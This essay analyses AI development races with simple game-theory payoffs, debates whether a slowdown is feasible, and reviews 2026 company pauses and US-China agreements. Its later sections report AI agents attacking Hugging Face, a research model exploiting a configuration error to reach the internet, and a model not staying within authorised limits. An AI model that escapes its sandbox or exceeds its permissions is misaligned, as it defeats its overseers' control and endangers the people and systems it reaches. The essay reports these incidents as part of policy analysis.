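Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives each developer's score for every outcome, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so they both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

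Now suppose that racing alone yields 2 instead of 4, because it leaves the developer with a system it can't control, which harms the developer too. A should still race if B races, but if B holds back, A now does better by holding back as well. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, holding back gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and holding back is better when *p* is higher.

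In this second game, holding back together and racing together are both stable, and the developers' expectations determine which one happens. A developer who is convinced that everyone else will race sets *p* near zero and races too, which gives the others good reason to expect a race.

More generally, if racing alone yields *v*, and *v* is below 3, holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *v*). With *v* at 1, a developer needs to be 33% confident that its rival will also hold back. With *v* at 2.9, it needs to be 91% confident, and if *v* is 3 or more, no amount of confidence is enough. So a moderate disagreement about how dangerous the technology is can lead people to opposite conclusions about whether cooperation makes sense.

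Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the payoffs are wrong in the usual comparison with an arms race. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI itself may win this one. If she is right, racing alone is worth much less than 4. Barnett and colleagues, who expect the benefits of full automation to far exceed its costs, would presumably score it much higher.

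The two developers may also disagree with each other. If B trusts its own safety methods, it will give racing alone a score of 4 and choose to race. Even if A thinks B is badly mistaken, A's best reply once it knows what B believes is to race as well, so one developer's overconfidence can prevent cooperation even when the other is cautious.

Inspection can make cooperation work even in the first game. Suppose A and B have agreed to hold back, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*, the cheat gets 1 when caught and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4 − 3*d*. That is less than the 3 it would get by holding back if *d* is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss more than half of cheats and still make cheating a losing choice, as long as they catch the rest before they gain an unbeatable lead.

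Each additional rival makes it less likely that all of them will hold back. If five rivals are each 90% likely to hold back, independently of one another, the chance that they all do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten rivals it is 35%.

These scores are invented, and real developers can slow down a little, watch what happens and choose again. Nobody can tell from the model which game the AI companies are in. But it shows that the dispute is about how much an uncontrolled system would hurt its own maker and whether rivals can check on each other.

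### Why slowing down might not work

A slowdown has to cover everyone who could build a dangerous system, and their number tends to grow. If the cost of training a system of a given ability halves every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. An agreement among today's leading developers would then have to include all of them.

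Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, said in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, since otherwise it would fail in the long run (quoted in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*). The AI researcher Nora Belrose feared that the global government needed to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny.

Some safety researchers add that a pause could make matters worse because chip makers would keep improving their products while AI developers waited. When the pause ended, developers could make one large jump in capability instead of several small ones, and people would have less time to notice problems.

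Others think going without AI would be too risky. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance that within a century people would "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". He still thought short, carefully planned pauses could help.

Even if every American company wanted to slow down, the American government might not let them fall behind China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models.

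### Why it might

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, makes a point like Sparrow's, that people who fear an AI takeover often respond by trying to build a safer machine first. She thinks they should at least consider not building such machines while nobody knows how dangerous they would be. Matuschak, in his notes *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, singles out her complaint that people hold the two approaches to wildly different standards of ambition. She says engineers who would happily try to create something like a god consider a treaty or a change in public opinion too difficult to attempt.

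Her complaint is fair. It doesn't show that slowing down is feasible, because both problems could be too hard to solve, but it does count against dismissing a slowdown without working on it first. Very few people had worked on it when she wrote.

AI Impacts makes a more specific argument, that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing a technology from spreading. Most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, where skilled people, investors, customers and reliable laws happen to come together. These clusters are difficult to build, and if regulation crushes one, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. A country that wants to copy an existing technology has a much easier job, because the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. About ten states have nuclear weapons, for instance, but by AI Impacts' reckoning only the United States and France developed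 them independently. (Preventing spread isn't hopeless either. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries.)

The argument matters more for AI than for most technologies because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other software. If the argument is right, people who want to hold back a dangerous system should act before someone trains it. They would then have to act while the danger is still a prediction, when voters and officials are hardest to persuade.

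AI Impacts thinks some features of the AI industry would make it easier than usual to regulate. At several stages of the supply chain for advanced chips, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most demanding work. The leading models also need enormous amounts of computing power, which is expensive and fairly easy to track. So only a small number of actors would have to coordinate, and inspectors would know where to look.

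AI Impacts replies to the point about falling costs that a long pause would slow the progress that makes training cheaper, because money and talented people would move to other industries. That is plausible for training methods but less so for chips, since people would still want faster computers for games, films and weather forecasts.

AI Impacts also thinks the police state is unnecessary. Ordinary regulation was enough to keep any new nuclear plant from being built in the United States from 1978 until 2023, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Few people in 1978 would have believed this could happen, and those who did might have expected it to take a war or a dictatorship. Barnett has argued that similar, gradually tightening regulation might hold AI research back for 50 years, though he thinks a thousand years would take something more drastic. That is a large concession from someone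 who calls full automation inevitable, because 50 years is longer than most AI policy tries to plan for.

AI Impacts doubts that a police state would sustain a thousand-year pause in AI development any better than ordinary laws would. Either would last only if each new generation believed it was worth keeping, and a police state wouldn't survive if its own elite stopped believing in it.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects to the assumption that humanity will always be as disorganised as it is now, and says Barnett and colleagues overlook the possibility that the way agency works at large scales could change. He concedes that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent today, but he thinks the trend is towards a civilisation that acts more deliberately and could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make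 human labour worthless as fast as they can.

Kulveit offers this as a sketch and doesn't say how to measure the trend. Treaties and international agencies could count as evidence for it, and their frequent failures as evidence against it. Still, the objection identifies a real gap in the game with fixed payoffs, which treats the ability to make and check agreements as given even though people can work to improve it. The events of 2026 offer a first test of whether they are getting better at it.

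### What the companies said

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

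The signatories describe being in much the same position as the players in the second game, who would hold back if they could count on the others to do the same. They asked for the means to arrange a pause, not for a pause itself. Nobody gave up anything by signing, so the statement is evidence of what these employees believe, but not yet evidence of restraint.

Dario Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic promised to do the first unilaterally. In January Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", so this was a considerable shift in emphasis, although setting a pace is much less than stopping.

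*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. It adds that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they like, but their proposals all depend on the others taking part.

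These endorsements, like the signatures on the July statement, required little sacrifice. They may still have had some effect on expectations, which the outcome of the second game depends on. A company that hears all its main rivals say they would like to slow down has some reason to raise its estimate of *p*, but it has much more reason to do so when a rival actually stops something.

### What the companies stopped

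After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company then resumed smaller training runs but kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run began again on 28 August. In its account of the episode, OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

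Even during the pause, Pachocki told reporters that there was an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in software it used, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI now bars internet access while it trains its most advanced models.

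Both pauses were temporary. The ban on internet access outlasted the second pause, so it is better described as a new condition on how OpenAI trains its models. The pauses provide little evidence about whether rivals can cooperate, because OpenAI had its own strong reason to stop. A company whose agents keep escaping faces lawsuits and angry customers whether or not its rivals slow down.

Late in September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This looks like a meaningful condition on release, since the company gave up revenue it could have had that autumn. But OpenAI had already built the model. AI Impacts' argument suggests that this is late to hold back, because someone could still steal an existing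 model, and a company can keep using one without selling it.

Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of these cases because no accident forced it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work from work on advancing its models.

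UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay was limited, since Anthropic kept selling its current models and continued its smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. It had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, so it could better afford to wait than most of its competitors. But Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January.

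At the start of December 2026 the delay was still in force. Six weeks is a short delay if the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling about every four and a half months. It is roughly a third of one doubling period, and OpenAI's 11 days are less than a tenth. Even so, Anthropic slowed its most important project without any promise that others would follow. In the first game, no developer would do that. Either Anthropic thinks that racing with an insecure model would hurt Anthropic, or it hopes that going first will change what the others do, or it thinks it will lose little by waiting six weeks. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether anyone else will do the same. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become,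 but they didn't announce a matching delay.

Amodei doesn't seem to expect goodwill to be enough. He argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, and he proposed requiring companies to assess the risks before each training run as well as before release. He also wanted regulators to be able to ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Such a law would do for American companies what the inspectors do in the game, but it would not cover Chinese companies.

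### What the governments agreed

The US government showed little interest in such a law. On 29 September the White House published an AI accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*. In December the signatories and the White House agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

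Those dates don't slow anyone down. The auditors could still matter, because a future agreement on the pace of AI development would need people who already know how to check what happens inside an AI company. But as far as the announced terms show, the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no rival or foreign government sees their findings.

In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one has "AI". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two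 sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed any global regulation that could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

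The chip limits support both sides of the argument about whether slowing AI down is feasible. A government can evidently restrict computing power, and Bessent claimed that China's own chips are probably many years behind. But Washington had to extend the rules because Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries that they weren't allowed to buy. The United States is also competing in the race by using its control over the supply to slow down a rival. The same control could help enforce a joint slowdown, though China would have to believe that American companies were being restricted too.

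If Bessent is right about the chips, the United States could probably slow down for a while without losing its lead. He concluded instead that the lead is too valuable to risk, as someone playing the first game would. His response suggests that the leader in a race may not be the one to relax.

In 2026 there were several temporary delays and some new conditions on training and release, but no lasting restraint on the development of capable AI. It's too early to conclude from this that nobody can slow AI, because most of these efforts were only a few months old in December and the companies made them without any enforcement. But the record does show that developers can want to slow down and still be far from doing so, since even four leading laboratories that publicly agreed on a slower pace had not arranged one three months later.

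### Rivalry and machines with their own aims

Even when they compete, companies and states have no more reason than customers to want an AI that chooses its own aims. In the game, such a system would lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 towards 2 or less. A developer that understood this would not build one, even if its rivals did.

Haste could still produce the machine, because looking for unwanted aims takes time and a developer who fears falling behind will be tempted to spend less time on it. The danger grows if companies use each new model to help build the next, since an unnoticed habit could affect later models. Gangwar reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, which presumably gives its staff a chance to look for such problems. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but perhaps not one that appears only in unusual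 conditions, as the conduct of OpenAI's agents did.

The two governments did accept one limit on AI's autonomy. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. He added that this had nothing to do with competition, which is plausible, since a military AI that started wars on its own would help neither side. The agreement restricts autonomy only in military use and does not limit the pace of development. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.
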